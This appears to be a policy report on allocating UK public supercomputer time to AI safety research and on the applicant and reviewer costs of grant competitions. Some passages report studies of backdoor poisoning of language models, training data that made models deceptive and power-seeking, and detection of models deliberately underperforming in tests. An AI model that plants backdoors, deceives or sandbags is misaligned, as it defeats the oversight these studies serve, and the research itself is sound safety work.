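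Both statements could be true. UKRI sets a budget for each call, so researchers might ask for 5 million GPU-hours when it is offering 2 million, even if some processors are idle at night. But spare capacity seems to be disappearing. London Economics saw signs that the machines' capacity was starting to limit demand, partly because the government's Sovereign AI programme now gives some of the time to start-ups. Bristol reports that Isambard-AI has already supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users. Its examples include work on the safety and security of AI systems, but it doesn't give the number of such projects.

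A crowded machine is a particular problem for experiments that need many processors at once. A user with 10,000 GPU-hours who needs 64 GPUs for an experiment must submit a job and wait until 64 are free at the same time. If hundreds of small jobs keep taking GPUs as they become free, she may wait days for each run, unless the operator holds some back for larger jobs and accepts that they will be idle in the meantime. UKRI and BIST can also pause the work of users on the larger access routes to make way for high-priority projects or urgent national needs.

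Meanwhile, other public processors go unused. Bede, a machine shared by a group of universities in northern England, can't meet demand for its newest GPUs but has spare time on its older V100s, according to the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026). The university is encouraging staff to apply for the V100s. They are good enough for many small experiments, but they have much less memory than modern chips, and the largest open models won't fit on a few of them. A count of all public GPUs would therefore overstate what safety researchers can use.

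Individual teams also waste computing time. Suppose a Gateway team spends eight of its 13 weeks getting its software to work. It then has to use nearly all its 10,000 GPU-hours in five weeks, which means running about 12 GPUs continuously. If it can't, the remaining hours lapse, because UKRI grants extensions only in exceptional circumstances.

Unused allocations do less harm than they seem to, and the harm falls mainly on the teams that hold them. An allocation is a right to join the queue, so if one team is slow to use its hours, the machine can run someone else's job. An operator that knows how much time teams usually leave unused can also promise more hours than it has, as airlines do with seats.

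UKRI lets a Gateway or Rapid Access project that has used over 90% of its hours ask once for another 50%. This is a sensible way to reward teams that are making progress without requiring a new application. But eligibility depends only on usage, so a team at 85% has a reason to run pointless jobs to qualify.

### Engineers and salaries

Software that works on a laboratory's own computer often fails on a supercomputer, where it may have to run across many processors at once, and those processors may be a different type. Zenith uses AMD chips, whereas most AI researchers write code for Nvidia's. Researchers who had adapted their code to Dawn's Intel chips had to adapt it again when Zenith replaced Dawn. Large AI groups have engineers to do this work, but a philosopher or economist who has just moved into AI safety probably doesn't. Broad access without technical help would therefore mostly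 benefit experienced researchers.

Funders have begun to pay for that help. UKRI's £76 million for four new national computing systems covers the equipment and five years of expert service, according to ITPro's *Four national compute resources launched for cutting-edge science and research*. NSF also gave the San Diego centre a separate grant to support research groups using cloud computing donated by Nvidia, according to Bruch's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant* (2024).

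The lack of money for salaries is a more serious limit. At £150,000 a year including overheads, the figure used earlier, one researcher costs £37,500 for the three months of a Gateway project. The computing is worth £20,000, so the award covers about a third of the project's cost. A university can often provide the rest by using a PhD student or a lecturer whose salary comes from its block grant, but a new charity usually can't.

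UK subsidy rules make this harder for organisations outside universities. Under Gateway's terms, the computing can make up at most 70% of the eligible costs when a small organisation does industrial research, and 45% when it develops a product. If UKRI valued the 10,000 GPU-hours at £20,000, the organisation would have to spend at least £8,600 of its own money on the research project, or £24,400 on the product. A company with paid staff may meet this requirement easily, but an AI safety non-profit with no other grant would have to find the money before it could accept the free computing.

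A researcher can apply separately for a cash grant and computing time, but she may not get both when she needs them. Suppose she wins a grant in March and needs until July to hire an engineer. If she gets Gateway time in April, it will run out just as the engineer arrives. She can ask UKRI to start the project up to a month after she applies, but she can't postpone it once she has the award. If she waits until July to apply, she may lose the lottery and have to pay an engineer who has no computing time.

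UKRI has avoided this problem in one of its fellowship schemes. Researchers who win a Turing AI Pioneer fellowship can have computing time on the AIRR set aside for them. According to UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource*, they must first request 10,000 GPU-hours through Gateway to test their software and fix technical problems before the fellowship begins. AISI could make the same arrangement for the winners of its next grant call, who could do this testing while they recruit.

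## The case for reserving computing time for AI safety research

UKRI sets computing time aside for the winners of one fellowship scheme. A government could do the same for the whole field of AI safety, by giving its projects exclusive or priority use of some computing time. Supporters argue that calls open to every field tend to favour other goals, and that some safety results matter only if researchers have tested them on large or recent models, which can take more computing time than most general awards provide.

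### Whether safety projects fit the general calls

The guidance for the AIRR's 2026 open access call, *AI open access call*, lists six priority areas, none of which is AI safety: engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research, quantum technology and "AI for scientific discovery".

A safety team could still have applied. "AI for scientific discovery" included the "development of novel algorithms and software tools", and the examples in the guidance were explicitly not a complete list. A new method for detecting deception in a model is a novel algorithm, so UKRI would probably have considered it eligible.

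Winning computing time would have been harder, because reviewers scored each proposal partly on how well it matched the priority areas. The reviewers were other applicants, many of whom presumably worked on fusion, medicine or materials. A physicist judging contributions to scientific discovery might reasonably give a low score to a study showing that a popular safeguard fails, even though such a study could be very valuable.

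The Innovator route had a similar bias. UKRI wanted projects that would "expand AI capabilities and push current AI boundaries", which is a poor description of most safety research. Gateway is easier for safety researchers, because UKRI lists suitable uses, such as testing new algorithms, instead of favoured fields. The bias therefore mostly affects the larger awards.

The government openly favours some fields over others. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) says it will place "big bets over small wins" and that capacity "will not be spread thinly". Supporters of a reserved share can argue that when ministers choose which fields to support, leaving out safety is also a choice. But the wording of a call for applications doesn't show how many safety teams applied or were awarded time, so it is only weak evidence that they lose out.

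### Why some safety research needs large models

AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute used Isambard-AI to study how an attacker could plant a "backdoor", a hidden vulnerability, in a language model. The attacker publishes harmful documents online and hopes that a developer will include them in the training data. Researchers had generally assumed that a larger model would need proportionally more of these documents. According to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, about 250 were enough across a wide range of model sizes, which researchers could not have learned from one small model.

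Such comparisons quickly become expensive. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens for each parameter. With the formula and processor speed used earlier for *Deep Ignorance*, one training run at each size would take roughly:

| Parameters | Tokens | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 83 |
| 3 billion | 60 billion | 750 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 8,300 |
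| 30 billion | 600 billion | 75,000 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 410,000 |

The computing required rises with the square of the model's size, because a larger model needs more work for each token and also more tokens. A Gateway award would be just enough for the three smallest models. The fourth takes about eight times as much computing as those three together, and the fifth almost five times as much as the other four together. If a team wants to know whether a danger grows or shrinks as models get larger, it is least likely to have enough computing time for the most informative run.

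Geodesic Research, working with AISI, also had to train its models from scratch. It tested whether training a model on many stories about deceptive AI makes the model deceptive, by writing artificial news, research articles and fiction and adding them to the training data. Examples of badly behaved AI led to deception and power-seeking, while examples of well-behaved AI had the opposite effect, even when they made up only 0.1% of the data. Bristol's summaries are no substitute for the papers, because Bristol runs the machine and is advertising its users' achievements.

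The need to test recent models is a weaker argument for reserving time. A very large open model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Each group of four GPUs in Isambard-AI shares about 864 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least two groups, or eight GPUs. Running it continuously on eight GPUs for four weeks would take about 5,400 GPU-hours, which a Gateway award could cover. Retraining it would take much more memory and time.

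### A quota on a public machine

The UK already gives one safety organisation, AISI, special access to its supercomputers. In November 2023 the government promised the new institute priority access to Isambard-AI, according to *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. DSIT went further in 2025 and guaranteed AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit their own tracks. Each allocates its own capacity, so AISI doesn't have to compete with fusion researchers.

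DSIT didn't specify the size of either track, and techUK, a trade association for technology companies, asked for more detail. The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertises priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing, but that figure is the value of the whole programme, including machines that many other researchers use. According to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026*, AISI has used Isambard-AI since the earliest pilots, for work ranging from daily coding to large training runs.

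Outside researchers have no such guarantee. Both studies above involved AISI, which suggests that working with the institute is one way to do large experiments. This option is less useful to a researcher whose topic doesn't interest AISI, or who wants to check AISI's own findings.

A quota for outside researchers could be fairly small. Five per cent of Isambard-AI's time is about 2.4 million GPU-hours a year, or 272 GPUs running continuously. At £2 an hour, that time would be worth £4.8 million, slightly less than the Challenge Fund.

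UKRI could create a quota without designing a new scheme. In the open access call, it gave each pool of applications its own share of the computing time, and it could add a safety pool with a guaranteed share. To stop applicants from scoring their direct rivals, UKRI would need either two safety pools that reviewed each other's proposals or reviewers from other fields. But 5% of that call's 8 million GPU-hours is only 400,000, slightly less than the largest training run in the table. A quota would have to cover the whole machine, or several calls, to support work on that scale.

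Reserving a percentage also means reserving more computing time as the AIRR grows. DSIT plans to make the AIRR 20 times as powerful by 2030, so a 5% share would then equal the entire AIRR of 2025. Safety researchers might not be able to use that much. A fixed number of GPU-hours, which UKRI could revise each year, would be less wasteful. The government has a good opportunity to decide how to reserve time, because it plans to spend £750 million on another AIRR supercomputer, according to DSIT's *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*.

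NAIRR has supported safety research without an explicit quota, though NSF's first call listed such research among several priorities. In *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, Bates counts more than 150 early awards and names AI safety as one of many subjects, along with permafrost and agricultural pests, but mentions no share reserved for it. In one project, doctoral students at the University of Utah tested whether language models remain reliable and trustworthy after being compressed to run on cheaper equipment.

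### Credits attached to a research grant

A funder can also reserve computing time by giving it only to researchers who have won a safety grant. When the Alignment Project opened, Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The company wanted researchers to use the credits for control experiments and to "stress test the safety of AI models".

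AISI planned to put together a package of cash, credits and expert advice for each winner, and considered a project's computing needs when deciding whether to fund it. If AWS's full £5 million were divided equally among the 60 projects, each would get about £83,000, enough for about 42,000 GPU-hours at £2 an hour. But economists working on incentives may need almost no computing time. If only 20 projects wanted credits, each could have £250,000, enough for 125,000 GPU-hours. Commercial prices may be higher than £2 an hour, which would reduce the number of GPU-hours.

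The main advantage is that a researcher who gets salaries and computing from the same funder can arrange for both to start together. Safety specialists have also already judged the project, so the researcher does not have to persuade a panel of physicists that it matters.

But credits are an expensive substitute for a public machine that has spare time, where an extra GPU-hour costs only the electricity.

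### Choosing a few ambitious projects

A government could instead offer most of the reserved time to a handful of teams. The Sovereign AI Unit tried this approach in 2025, though not for safety. Its call for time on Isambard-AI opened on 30 June and closed on 7 July, and applicants had to answer 17 questions. An independent panel of AI researchers judged them on three criteria, as set out in the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025):

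- The project matches one of the priority areas.
- It is highly ambitious, or offers a significant opportunity that would be impossible without Isambard-AI.
- The team has used GPUs for advanced AI research before, and can show that a shortage of computing, not of expertise, is holding it back.

The third criterion sensibly protects against waste, since a team that has never trained a model could spend months learning how, but it also excludes most newcomers. A one-week deadline has the same effect, because only a group that has already planned an experiment can write a good application in that time.

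The call's priority areas were fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials discovery, and defence and national security. Only research groups in universities and public research organisations could apply. A team studying how deception develops in AI models might have fitted under fundamental research, and one studying AI-assisted cyberattacks under national security. But the call was meant for people developing advanced AI capabilities, so both teams would have been competing with projects closer to its main purpose.

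The unit's later route for start-ups is slightly more open to safety research. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists "trust & assurance" among its focus areas. Successful companies in Sovereign AI's portfolio can receive up to a million GPU-hours each, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. One award of that size could cover the whole series of training runs in the table twice. But universities and charities can't use this route, and the first round has closed.

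For safety research, a government could keep the quick application and the test of experience but replace the priority areas with a few research questions, such as whether a method for detecting deception still works on much larger models. With 2.4 million GPU-hours, it could give three teams 800,000 each.

### Computing time and access to models

GPU-hours don't give a researcher access to a company's model, though the two are easy to confuse because a company often provides both through the same service. A researcher who uses a model through an interface sends it questions and receives answers, while the model runs on the company's processors. If she has the weights, the files containing the model's parameters, she can run the model on a publicly funded computer, examine its internal calculations and retrain it.

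| Safety question | Access needed | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Can users trick a commercial chatbot into giving dangerous help? | The company's interface | Model credits; few or no GPU-hours |
| Can an attacker retrain a model to remove its safeguards? | Weights, or a service that allows retraining | Often a small award, but more for the largest models |
| Is a model deliberately doing badly in tests? | An interface for simple methods; weights or special access for better ones | Often a small award |
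| Does the training data make a model deceptive? | None, if the team trains its own models | Large awards |
| Is a company's next model dangerous? | An agreement with the company before release | Varies, as the company may run the model itself |

A quota of computing time can do little in some cases, such as research on detecting "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms in tests. AISI tested ten detection methods by having one team try to catch models that another team had prepared. According to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, Sid Black of AISI concluded that current methods may not be reliable and that the better ones need deep access to the model, which outside testers often lack.

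AISI has priority on public computers and separate agreements with companies that let it test leading models before release. A government that wants outsiders to do similar work would have to negotiate access to the models for them too, and companies might refuse for fear that someone would steal or misuse the models.

Some companies give researchers a way to study open models without managing a supercomputer. Thinking Machines, for example, offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its retraining service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Suggested subjects include safeguards that survive retraining, and whether removing dangerous information from the training data makes a model less useful to an attacker. Researchers can use the credits only on models that Tinker supports.

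### Objections to a reserved share

The obvious objection is that reserved processors may stand idle while others wait. Start-ups requested more than 67 million GPU-hours from the Sovereign AI programme in three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is more than Isambard-AI could supply in a year. One company, Prima Mente, used an award of a million GPU-hours to train a model that looks for different types of Alzheimer's disease. If safety teams left a million reserved hours unused, a similar project might not happen.

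This is a strong argument against locking other users out, but the operator doesn't have to do that. It could let anyone use the reserved GPUs, provided their jobs save their progress and stop when a safety team needs the machine. UKRI and BIST can already pause projects on the larger routes for urgent work. The other users would lose some time to interruptions, but few hours would be wasted.

Relabelling is harder to prevent. Suppose a general call funds one proposal in ten and a reserved pool funds one in two. A team that wants to make a medical chatbot more accurate then has a good reason to describe inaccuracy as a safety problem, and that description wouldn't be entirely false. UKRI could copy the NSF's rule against projects that improve safety mainly as a side effect, but it would still need experts to apply the rule.

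Even genuine safety research can make AI more capable. Thinking Machines points out that the skills a model needs to find and repair security flaws can also help an attacker exploit them. It suggests training a model in defensive skills and then measuring how much both defenders and attackers gain. A funder could require such a test before giving a cybersecurity project a large award. A test would be much harder to design for a method that makes models follow instructions better, since that helps people with good and bad intentions alike.

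Computing credits donated by companies let researchers avoid the queue for public machines but make them dependent on the donor, even if it doesn't influence what they study. A team that builds its software around one company's service may have to rewrite it when the credits run out. A government that wants to support a field for ten years should therefore treat credits as a supplement to public computing.

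### What usage data would decide

The case for a quota depends heavily on whether good safety proposals lose to equally good proposals in other fields. UKRI could find out by labelling the safety applications in each call and asking reviewers to score technical quality separately from fit with the priority areas. If 30% of technically strong proposals in other fields win computing time but only 10% of strong safety proposals do, the priorities are probably keeping safety research out. If both figures are 30%, safety researchers don't need a quota to compete, even if they win only a few awards.

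A low number of applications would be harder to interpret. Safety teams might not need the time, or they might have read the list of priorities and decided not to apply. UKRI could ask researchers who had used Gateway for safety work why they didn't apply for more time.

The case for reserving computing time also depends on the size of safety teams' experiments. If nearly all projects need less than 10,000 GPU-hours, shorter waits for Gateway would help more than a reserved share. If many teams stop at models with 10 billion parameters because they can't get enough computing time for the next size, a few large reserved awards would help more. Operators' logs record what people used but not the experiments they abandoned, so the funder would also have to ask each team what it had planned.

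AISI's own track may be the least disruptive source of computing time for independent safety researchers. The government could publish how many GPU-hours AISI receives each year, how many it uses and how many go to outside partners. If AISI regularly leaves a third of its time unused, it could offer that third to independent researchers without taking time from other fields. If it uses all its time, ministers would have to decide whose time to cut, at least until the new machine is ready.

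## What assessment costs in applicants' time and expert staff

Whether a government gives out cash or computing time, it usually asks researchers to write applications and experts to judge them. Both groups lose time they could have spent on research. In AI safety the experts' time is especially scarce, because most people who can tell a promising proposal from a hopeless one could also do the research.

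### Why applicants put in so much effort

Economists use contest theory to study situations where people pay to compete for a prize and the losers don't get their money back. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2018) applies this theory to research grants. A research funder has little use for proposals except to find the best ideas, whereas the organiser of a programming contest wants the programs that people submit. Most of the time spent writing proposals is therefore lost to science.

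In the model, each researcher has an idea of a certain value and decides how strong a proposal to write. A stronger proposal takes more time, but a good idea is easier to write up well than a poor one. She chooses the strength that gives her the highest payoff:

payoff = (value of the project + private rewards) × chance of funding − (1 − k) × cost of writing

An applicant who writes a proposal gives up the research she could have done in the same time, and k is the share of that loss she recovers because writing sharpens her ideas. Private rewards, such as promotion or prestige, benefit her but not the funder.

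Suppose a funder has three grants, its reviewers never make mistakes, and the fourth-best idea is worth 60 days of research. The applicant with that idea would spend up to 60 days on a proposal if that were enough to win. The three applicants with better ideas must therefore write proposals so strong that she would need 60 days to match them. Because their ideas are better, this might take them 45 or 50 days each. If the funder has only one grant, the winner must outdo the applicant with the second-best idea, who would be willing to spend even longer.

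Gross and Bergstrom illustrate the model with ideas worth between 0.25 and 1, where the best ideas are rare and k is one-third. With perfect reviewers and no private rewards, their formulas give these results:

| Share of researchers funded | Average value of a funded project | Research lost to writing, per grant | Loss as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 58% |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 78% |
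| 7.5% | 0.86 | 0.73 | 85% |

A more selective funder gets better projects, but the effort applicants put into proposals rises faster than the value of the projects. Private rewards, such as promotion for winning grants, make this worse because researchers work harder on proposals for the same money. Science can then lose more from the time spent applying to a very selective call than it gains from the funded projects. Reviewers' mistakes help a little, since applicants have less reason to spend another week improving an excellent proposal if reviewers may not notice.

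In the model, a partial lottery works better, with reviewers deciding only who is good enough to enter the draw. If the funder can support 7.5% of researchers and lets the best 45% into the lottery, the average value of a funded project falls from 0.86 to 0.66, but the loss falls from 0.73 to 0.38. The net gain per grant therefore roughly doubles, from 0.13 to 0.28.

Gross and Bergstrom did not take their parameters from data, so these numbers illustrate how the model works and don't estimate how much real competitions waste. The model also suits long-running competitions, whose applicants know their chances from experience, and the Alignment Project was new. In the model, people with weaker ideas wouldn't have applied if reviewers were perfect, but AISI rejected over 700 teams.

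The harm done by failed applications also depends on what the applicants would otherwise have been working on. If an economist spends a week on an alignment proposal that is rejected, that week is taken almost entirely from economics research, and she may have learned enough to go on working on alignment. A minister responsible only for AI safety could reasonably worry less about the lost time than a science minister would.

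### How long applications take

In 2013, Danielle Herbert and colleagues published a survey of applicants to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. The applicants spent an average of 38 days on a new proposal and 28 on a resubmission, according to *Can't We Do Better?*, a later study of the costs and benefits of proposal writing.

Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, report that the applicants' time in the Australian survey was worth 14% of the funding. They also provide newer figures for the UK, from a survey of applicants, reviewers and panel members in four schemes at the Medical Research Council and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Lead applicants spent a median of 25 days preparing an application, and their co-applicants spent six. Including the reviewers' and panel members'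 time, the average application cost £24,445. The cost of the whole competition, as a share of the money awarded, is then:

(cost of one application ÷ average amount requested) ÷ success rate = (£24,445 ÷ £849,030) ÷ 0.23 ≈ 13%

An application costs only about 3% of the sum requested, but the funders receive more than four applications for every grant they award. Applicants bear 89% of the cost, reviewers 7% and panel members 4%. The estimate excludes the cost of the funders' own staff. Only 11% of the people surveyed replied, and those annoyed by the process may have been more willing to reply.

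Women and non-white applicants spent significantly more days on an application than others, so a competition may take more time from some groups than from others. The extra days don't seem to improve their chances. Ted and Courtney von Hippel surveyed psychologists and astronomers applying for US federal grants and found no relation between time spent on a proposal and whether it won. This is compatible with the contest model, in which people with better ideas need less time to write a strong proposal.

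Some of the time spent applying is useful to applicants. In the UK survey, 80% of applicants said that writing an application had improved their thinking at least somewhat, and 85% said it had helped them form new collaborations.

Block funding is cheaper to assess. Pollitt and colleagues cite an estimate that the REF in 2021 cost universities and funding bodies £471 million, or 3% to 4% of the money that depends on it. A competition that costs 13% has to choose considerably better projects to make up the difference. A competition for AI safety research probably does, because so little of a university's block grant goes to the subject.

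### What the Alignment Project cost its applicants

If applications to the Alignment Project had cost 3% of the sums requested, as in the UK schemes, the competition would have cost 38% of the money awarded, because the success rate was about 7.5%. AISI avoided much of this cost by asking for a short expression of interest first. The saving depends on how long the short form took to complete. The following estimate is based on assumptions, not AISI's records.

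Suppose each of the 800 teams spent three working days on its expression of interest, and each of the 101 shortlisted teams spent another 15 on the full application. The total is 3,915 days, or 65 days for each of the 60 awards. A researcher's day costs about £680, based on the earlier figure of £150,000 a year and 220 working days. The applicants' time would then be worth £2.7 million, or 10% of the £27 million fund. If each expression of interest took six days instead of three, the cost would rise to £4.3 million, or 16%.

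### How many experts a call needs

Assessing applications usually takes time away from AI safety research, while applying may take time away from work in another field. AISI's timetable allowed one week between the deadline for expressions of interest and the shortlist. There were 800 forms, and if two people each spent half an hour on every form, the reading alone took 800 hours. That is a full week's work for 21 people at 37.5 hours each.

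The table adds the later stages. The middle column assumes that a sponsor spent three hours a week with each shortlisted team for four weeks, that three reviewers spent five hours each on every full application, and that monitoring a project takes four hours a month for a year. The five hours are in line with *Surveys of current status in biomedical science grant review*, in which the largest group of reviewers said they spent four to six hours on a proposal and more than a quarter said they spent at least ten.

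| Task | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 800 expressions of interest | 200 hours (one reading of 15 minutes) | 800 hours (two readings of 30 minutes) | 2,400 hours (three readings of an hour) |
| Sponsoring 101 teams for four weeks | 404 hours (1 hour a week) | 1,212 hours (3 hours a week) | 2,424 hours (6 hours a week) |
| Reviewing 101 full applications | 606 hours (two reviewers, 3 hours each) | 1,515 hours (three reviewers, 5 hours each) | 4,040 hours (four reviewers, 10 hours each) |
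| Following 60 projects | 720 hours (6 months, 2 hours a month) | 2,880 hours (12 months, 4 hours a month) | 8,640 hours (24 months, 6 hours a month) |
| **Total** | **1,930 hours** | **6,407 hours** | **17,504 hours** |
| Years of full-time work, at 1,650 hours a year | 1.2 | 3.9 | 10.6 |

At £150,000 a year per expert, the middle estimate comes to about £580,000, or 2% of the fund, and the high estimate to about 6%. Assessment is therefore affordable, but the number of experts needed changes too quickly for any institute to hire and dismiss specialists to match. In the middle case, the funder needs 21 experts for one week, eight for the next four weeks, about ten for the final reviews and then fewer than two until the projects end.

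Monitoring the projects takes more time than any other task in the middle and high estimates. If the average project lasts two years instead of one, the middle estimate rises by 2,880 hours, while halving the time for the first reading saves only 400 hours. A government that wants to enforce milestones has to keep paying experts long after it announces the winners.

A fairly small group seems to have done the reading. In a social media post on 27 November 2025, Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, wrote that he and the alignment team had reviewed more than 800 applications and found about 100 very promising. Eight people doing all 1,600 readings in the planned week would have had about 11 minutes for each.

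Irving also wrote that the project was £13 million to £17 million short of funding the promising applications. AISI was still looking for money eight days after its planned deadline for announcing decisions. Some of the 41 teams that failed at the second stage may therefore have been rejected for lack of money rather than because the panel disliked their proposals. In the middle estimate, sponsors spent almost 500 hours helping those 41 teams. A funder could avoid some of this work by settling its budget first and shortlisting fewer teams.

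### What an assessor has to know

Someone assessing a proposal to prove that a training method will produce an honest AI model must be able to follow the mathematics and tell whether the result would apply to anything like a real model. Resolution points out that some simpler learning algorithms come with guarantees of this kind but neural networks, the technology behind today's leading models, do not. A good mathematician from outside the field might correctly judge that the proof will succeed without realising how little it would cover.

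Someone assessing a proposed experiment should know whether somebody has already tried the idea, whether the team has asked for enough computing time, and whether the result will still matter when companies release their next models. She should also consider whether the work might make AI more dangerous.

Even specialists can disagree about how to define a research problem. The manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund, a small private fund, wants research on making AI systems willing to let people correct them. In his first funding round in 2026, many applicants thought corrigibility meant obeying commands, or being controlled so tightly that disobedience is impossible. Many also proposed to test whether current chatbots resist correction, which he considers easy and not very interesting. An AI researcher without this specialty on a government panel might have given some of these proposals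 good marks.

Funders who can't find the right expert may turn down good work. ACX Grants, a programme run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, received 656 applications on many subjects in 2021. The organiser told unsuccessful applicants on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021) that he had sometimes rejected a project because he couldn't find anyone qualified to evaluate it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Blank Checks for Black Boxes* describes a similar shortage in the US government. The memo covers grants for projects that use AI, such as facial recognition in public housing, but its criticisms would also apply to grants for safety research. Expertise in AI varies between review panels, and reviewers who lack it can fund poor projects. After the award, agencies' audits usually look for fraud and financial mistakes, so they would not reveal that a research method had stopped working.

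### When assessors and applicants are the same people

The skills that make a good assessor also make a good research leader. Resolution says a shortage of experienced researchers to found new teams is one of the things that stop funders from spending their money. It hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and admits that it may add to the shortage. In its grant announcement, Resolution says it pays well above the norm for non-profits and universities, though its staff won't get shares worth as much as those at the leading AI companies. AISI has to recruit from the same group, and its technical staff already include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

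AISI lost several experts to Resolution in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, who had formally joined AISI in April 2024, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he would soon leave to start a non-profit but planned to remain an adviser. He gave family reasons for moving back to California. The statement is undated, but he mentions AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model, so he can't have written it before the spring of 2026.

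Two other members of AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, helped found Resolution, and more of the team's researchers joined them. According to Resolution, the team had run the Alignment Project. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, later introduced Irving on its podcast as Resolution's cofounder and chief scientist. The interviewer, Tom Reed, had also worked at AISI, testing models before their release.

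AISI gave no reason for not holding the second round it had promised, and the order of events doesn't prove that these departures were the cause. The departures do show that a funder can quickly lose the people who know why it chose each project. That knowledge isn't lost to the field, however, since the researchers are now working on alignment full-time.

People who move between funders and research groups bring conflicts of interest. Suppose 60 people in a country can judge alignment proposals. If 25 of them apply for grants, 15 have recently worked with an applicant, and ten work for AI companies with a stake in the results, only ten are left without a conflict. If three of the ten must read each of 101 full applications, each has about 30 to read. At five hours per application, that is four weeks' work.

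ARIA's *Project review and selection process* (2024) sets much the same rule as ARPA-E for directors with a conflict of interest. Another director leads the evaluation, and the conflicted director can't see the proposal. This works if the agency has another director who understands the subject, which it may not in a specialised field like alignment theory.

The Alignment Project has expert advisers who lead research groups, including Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research. AISI says they guide the project's direction and research focus. Advising creates less of a conflict of interest than scoring proposals would, but the advisers could still steer the call towards subjects their own groups work on.

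Even careful safeguards may not satisfy the public. In September 2026, Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, took a senior job at Anthropic and planned to remain chair. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that the government department responsible for ARIA had reviewed the arrangement and agreed safeguards, including that he would withdraw from any business where a conflict could arise. ARIA is also an Anthropic customer. The chair of the House of Commons science committee called this a clear conflict of interest, and five days after starting at Anthropic, Clifford announced that he would leave ARIA. Nobody has accused him of acting improperly. A strict ban on such overlaps would be easier to defend in Parliament, but in a field this small it would exclude many of the people whose judgement a funder most needs.

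### Borrowing experts and delegating decisions

AISI used more than 150 outside reviewers for the roughly 300 applications to its Systemic Safety Grants. If two people read each application, each reviewer had only about four to judge. Outside reviewers meet the need for many people for a short time, but much of the time they spend is taken from their employers or families. In the biomedical survey, 28% of reviewers always did this work in their own time and 7% had protected hours for it.

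A funder can also ask applicants to review each other's proposals, as UKRI does for its larger awards of computing time. If 800 teams each read five expressions of interest, at half an hour apiece, the reviews would take 2,000 hours in total but only two and a half hours per team. The supply of reviewers grows with the number of applications, which helps when nobody knows how many will arrive. However, an economist who is new to alignment may be no better than a civil servant at judging a proposal on training methods. Applicants' scores might be good enough to remove the weakest third, but specialists should probably choose among the rest.

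A secondment brings an expert into government for a limited period while her old job stays open. The Federation of American Scientists recommends such exchanges for grant review boards, along with a group of technical experts who could advise several agencies in turn. The US National Science Foundation has long borrowed academics to help run its programmes.

A month's secondment would suit the selection stage, when the funder briefly needs many people, but it would be less suitable for research sponsors. Even a sponsor who stayed six months would leave a year-long project without the one official who understands it. The funder would also need a rule about when she and her colleagues could apply for its money. If she must wait two years, and grants are her group's main income, she will probably refuse the secondment.

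A government could instead give a fixed sum to a specialist funder and let it choose the projects. Such a funder can move quickly, as Coefficient Giving did with Resolution's grant, and officials would need to judge one funder every few years instead of 800 proposals. But delegation relieves the shortage of assessors only if the funder already employs them, because a funder that has to recruit may well recruit from AISI.

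Specialist funders may also rely too much on people they already know. The manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund often learns more from an applicant's history than from the application. He worries that this gives well-known people too much money and makes the field insular. A research organisation that funds other groups has a further conflict of interest, because it may be competing with them for staff and donations. A government that delegates funding decisions should at least require the funder to publish its awards and any links with the recipients.

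### Whether shorter forms save time

A short first stage might save time. In the UK survey by Pollitt and colleagues, many applicants suggested submitting only the scientific case at first, then providing detailed budgets and data plans if it passed.

Two attempts to reduce applicants' workload had disappointing results. Gross and Bergstrom report that in 2012 two divisions of the US National Science Foundation replaced their twice-yearly competition with an annual two-stage one. Applicants' total workload did not fall meaningfully, and the divisions later abandoned the system. In 2014, Australia's health research council halved the length of its application form, but researchers spent more time on their proposals.

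One explanation comes from the contest model, in which applicants decide how much effort to make based on the value of the grant and the number of rivals. A shorter form changes neither, so applicants may spend the hours they save on rewriting the remaining pages. A short form can also attract more applicants. In the two-stage process of New Zealand's Marsden Fund, applicants spend about three-quarters of their writing time on the first stage, according to estimates that Pollitt and colleagues cite.

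A small Australian health scheme did better. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* reports that applicants spent an average of about seven days on a proposal and received a decision within six to eight weeks. But in the first round of 2012, 74 eligible teams spent around 500 days competing for six awards worth A$275,000 in total, or about one day of writing for every A$550 awarded.

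AISI's short form probably saved applicants time, because most teams never had to write a full application and the tight word limits left little to polish. The saving could shrink if AISI repeats the call and applicants learn that almost nine in ten teams fail at the first stage. They would have good reason to spend two weeks on 1,200 words. A funder can limit the extra work by publishing the call only a few weeks before the deadline, though this would be hardest on people who are busy or hear about the call late.

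### Sorting applications with AI

The Corrigibility Research Fund tried using AI as a second assessor in 2026. Its manager read every application and rated it very promising, promising or not promising. He then gave 93 of the applications to Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, with a description of his methods, and asked for a rating and an explanation for each.

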